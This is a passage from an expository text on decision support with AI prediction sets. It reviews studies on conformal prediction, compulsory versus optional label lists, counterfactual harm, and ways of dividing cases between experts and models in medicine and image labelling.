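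To find the best cut-off, a designer has to know how accurate the expert would be with each possible list. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, estimated this from the mistakes people make without help. They assumed that when the software removes a label, the expert picks among the remaining labels in the same proportions as before. If a dermatologist calls 60% of melanomas "melanoma", 30% "mole" and 10% "keratosis", removing "keratosis" would raise her accuracy on melanomas to 60/90, or 67%.

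They tested the method on 10,000 photographs in ten categories, which people had labelled with 94.7% accuracy. With the best of three classifiers, which was 96.4% accurate alone, the simulated person reached 99.0% accuracy, compared with 98.0% using lists of a fixed length. The 99.0% and 98.0% are forecasts because, in the paper's words, "no real experts actually used our decision support system".

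The assumption about removed labels may be too generous, because someone who has misread a photograph may switch to another wrong label. The researchers also simulated a person who gained nothing from a list unless the true label was the only one on it. She still did better with the lists than without them, because accurate classifiers produced many lists with only the true label. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the system deciding easy cases for her, and doesn't depend on how well she chooses from a list.

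### Compulsory and optional sets

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then tested the idea on people, collecting 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants recruited through the website Prolific. The participants, called experts in the paper, were laypeople sorting 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, chairs and trucks. Working alone, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

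Some participants had to choose a label from the prediction set, while others could also click "Other" and pick any label. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate at every competitive cut-off, even though the others could still be right when the set left out the true label.

The researchers explain this by comparing two counts from the optional version. There were fewer cases where the set omitted the right label and people still chose it than cases where the set contained the right label and people chose a wrong one. This comparison is imprecise because the second count includes people who chose a wrong label from the set, which they could also have done in the compulsory version. A better test would count how often people chose a label outside a set that contained the right one. The finding that compulsory sets worked better doesn't depend on this explanation.

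The study also found the cut-off from people's real answers instead of from a simulated expert. This method assumes that someone who picks the right label from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that included it. One answer then shows what would have happened under many other cut-offs, so the search starts in the middle and each answer settles at least half of the remaining ones. The cut-offs found this way gave higher accuracy than the one based on the simulated expert. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual, because a person can't judge the same photograph afresh with two different lists. On average, though, participants did better with shorter lists that contained the right label, except on easy photographs.

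The same approach has since worked for a series of actions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires, in which an AI agent limited the moves they could make. Players whose moves were limited did about 30% better than players without help and over 2% better than the agent alone. This result shows complementarity, but a game in which an AI agent far outperforms unaided people is very different from diagnosis.

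### Prediction sets as advice

Prediction sets can also help people who are free to ignore them. In a preregistered experiment, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) gave 450 online participants one of three tasks: recognizing objects photographed from odd angles, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a prediction set whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they included the correct label about equally often.

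People given prediction sets were more accurate on every task than people given three labels, and more accurate than people without help. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. But on two of the three tasks, people with sets were less accurate than the model's first choice. On the emotion task they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model.

Participants knew how often the sets contained the right answer, and they chose from the sets almost exactly that often. On the emotion task, both figures were 92%. The matching rates don't show that participants left the sets on the right occasions, but leaving at the wrong times wasn't their main problem. They got about 41% of the comments wrong, and only about 8% of the sets lacked the right answer, so the set contained the right answer in at least four out of five of their mistakes.

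A longer list makes this problem worse. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 online participants each label 16 photographs, using 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 with effects such as snow or blur. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's top label, 64% with its top ten and 66% with a prediction set. The top-label and top-ten displays also showed the model's confidence.

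On distorted photographs that were easy for the model, people who saw sets of labels were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for people who saw only the top label. The table shows the results for distorted photographs that were hard for the model.

| Average length of the prediction set | No help | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
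| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets clearly helped in the first row. In the second row, they only avoided the harm the other displays caused, and a list of 91 labels hardly narrows the choice.

Google has developed a tool that uses a patient's history and photographs to produce prediction sets for skin conditions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports that, in a 2021 study by Ayush Jain and others, physicians and nurses who used this tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is some evidence for giving professionals a list, but it doesn't show whether they should have to choose from it.

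### When the best list omits the likeliest label

Conformal prediction ignores which labels the expert tends to confuse, so its lists may not be the ones that help her most. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is easy to adapt to skin lesions. A lesion has a 40% chance of being a mole, a 35% chance of being a melanoma and a 25% chance of being a keratosis. The dermatologist recognizes 60% of melanomas and 60% of keratoses, and calls the rest moles. When the lesion is a mole, she picks one of the three labels at random.

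| Labels on the list | Her expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mole | 40% |
| Mole, melanoma | 41% |
| Mole, melanoma, keratosis | 49% |
| Melanoma, keratosis | 60% |

The last list is the best because she never confuses melanomas with keratoses. Conformal prediction can't produce this list because it adds labels in order of their scores, and "mole" has the highest score. The example also shows a risk of maximizing average accuracy, because the best list guarantees a wrong diagnosis for every patient with a mole, the largest group.

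De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best list of labels is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP, and that even getting close is hard in the worst case. They proposed a shortcut that builds each list one label at a time, adding whichever label most improves the expert's expected accuracy. On one set of noisy photographs, a simulated person scored 77.1% alone, 91.9% with lists from the best conformal method, and 92.5% with lists from the shortcut, so the conformal lists already supplied most of the gain. The shortcut also used the exact rule by which the simulated person chose, which no designer would have for a real expert.

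### A guarantee on average

A 95% guarantee means that the lists contain the right diagnosis for at least 95% of patients on average. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers in applied fields sometimes misread it as a 95% chance for each particular patient. Suppose a clinic sees 900 moles and 100 melanomas. If its lists contain the right diagnosis for 882 of the moles and 68 of the melanomas, they meet the 95% target exactly. But if clinicians must choose from the lists, they will misdiagnose the other 32 melanomas.

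Designers can set separate targets for groups of patients or for each diagnosis, but this requires more held-out cases. No method can guarantee 95% for every individual case without assumptions about the data. The overall rate is also uncertain when the clinic has few held-out cases. With 99, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%, depending on which lesions they include. If the clinic buys a new camera, the old photographs may no longer represent its new cases, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

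Hullman and colleagues also argue that it is unclear how an expert should use a set, because it doesn't show which label is more likely. If a set contains "mole" and "melanoma", the chance of melanoma could be 10% or 60%, so a dermatologist can't tell from the set whether to order a biopsy. She could decide if she had a calibrated probability of melanoma and had judged how bad a missed melanoma would be.

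### Harm to people the expert would have got right

Suppose the expert with 80% accuracy judges 1,000 cases, and the sets omit the true label in 50 of them. She would have got 30 of those 50 right on her own.

| Cases | Number | Right alone | Right with compulsory sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the truth | 950 | 770 | 836 |
| Set omits the truth | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 836 |

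She gains 36 correct answers overall, but 30 patients whom she would have diagnosed correctly without the system get a wrong diagnosis. A bare label can do the same kind of harm if it leads her to drop a correct answer, but she at least has a chance to resist it.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm and developed a way to limit it. A hospital collects cases with known diagnoses, along with the answers its experts gave unaided. For each possible cut-off, it counts how often an expert was right alone but the set would have omitted the correct diagnosis. It then uses only cut-offs that keep this rate below a chosen limit, with a small margin for chance. The hospital can do this before using the system with any patient.

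The count of 30 is correct only if a shorter list never causes the expert to miss a true label she would have picked from the full list. If shorter lists only help on average, they may also have confused her on some of the 950 cases. Her unaided answers then show only that the harm lies between 30 and 210 cases, because she got 180 of the 950 wrong alone. The researchers found that the gap between these two bounds was often large in their data too.

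In tests on the noisy photographs, every cut-off that removed any labels caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A hospital that adopted that limit would have to give up some accuracy. The limit applies to the average harm across patients, so the harm could still fall mostly on one group. The method also treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

A professional may refuse to use software that forbids the answer she believes is right. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output, and a compulsory set removes that freedom. Straitouri and colleagues reply that pilots already fly aircraft that restrict their choices in normal operation, and that an expert could still switch the system off in extreme circumstances. But a limit that blocks the right answer in one case in 20 is harder to defend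 than one that blocks only dangerous manoeuvres. The design was also meant to relieve the expert of judging when the model is wrong, and she would still have to do that to decide when to switch the system off.

### Dividing cases between expert and model

When there are only two possible labels and the expert must choose from a prediction set, the set only determines whether the model or the expert decides each case. If the set contains one label, the model has decided, and if it contains both, the expert decides as she would without the set. An institution can divide the cases this way directly by letting the model decide those on which it is reliable.

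In the earlier example of 700 lesions, the dermatologist is right on 80% of them, while the software is right on 95% of the 500 easy ones and 60% of the 200 hard ones. Suppose that when a label contradicts her, she accepts it 60% of the time, whether the lesion is easy or hard.

| Design | Easy lesions right | Hard lesions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 400 | 160 | 560 |
| She sees a label for every lesion | 445 | 136 | 581 |
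| She sees a label for easy lesions only | 445 | 160 | 605 |
| The software decides the easy lesions | 475 | 160 | 635 |

The bottom design is the most accurate because it doesn't depend on how she responds to labels. But it requires the software to identify the easy lesions. It causes counterfactual harm too, because the software gets 25 easy lesions wrong and she would have got 20 of those right.

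Participants in the fact-checking experiment did better when the model decided the cases it was confident about, and for X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues calculated a similar benefit. Rajpurkar and Topol's call for separate roles in radiology goes beyond dividing cases. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Their proposal has three models, which a hospital could combine:

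- **AI first:** AI does the opening part of the work, such as summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist interprets the images, and AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

The closest real-world test of the first model is the Colorado child-protection trial, where children came to less harm when teams had a score based only on the family's past. That result supports giving the software a separate part of the evidence, but it is weaker support for another use that Rajpurkar and Topol suggest for this model, in which AI reviews chest X-rays overnight. If the radiologist then reads the same X-rays with the AI's findings in front of her, she again has to weigh the AI's opinion against her own.

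The other two models don't entirely avoid the problem either. A radiologist has to check a report that AI has drafted, and the physicians in Pakistan scored lower when the chatbot's recommendations contained errors. Under case allocation, the radiologist would still have to combine two opinions on the shared cases, some of which are likely to be difficult.

Another problem with letting AI clear cases alone is that nobody finds out what it missed unless someone checks those cases. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample, but rare mistakes are hard to find this way. If the software misses a disease in two of every 1,000 scans it clears, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing no misses. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, with results shared openly. They also want a clinical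 certification process for these systems, which they say no single agency is equipped to run.

### Advising only on some cases

An institution that wants an expert to make every decision can still choose when to show her the model's output. In the example with 700 lesions, the dermatologist gets 24 more right if the institution hides the labels on hard lesions than if it shows her every label. The total is still 30 lower than if the model decided the easy lesions, because she rejects some of its correct labels.

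For the distorted photographs with the longest prediction sets, seeing the model's top label or top ten labels made people less accurate than they were without help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases. The software could do this automatically, since it can measure the length of a set without knowing the true label. But set length doesn't identify every case in which advice does harm. On hard photographs with shorter sets, seeing the top label also lowered accuracy, while seeing the prediction set nearly doubled it. A designer therefore has to test each kind of advice on each kind of case, with people who resemble the experts who will use it.

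As with the X-ray allocation, withholding the model's output hints to the expert that the case is hard. She may then examine it more carefully, which would be useful. But she may also put more trust in the labels she does see, so the 60% acceptance rate in the example might change. More trust would help her on most easy lesions but hurt her on the 5% that the software gets wrong.
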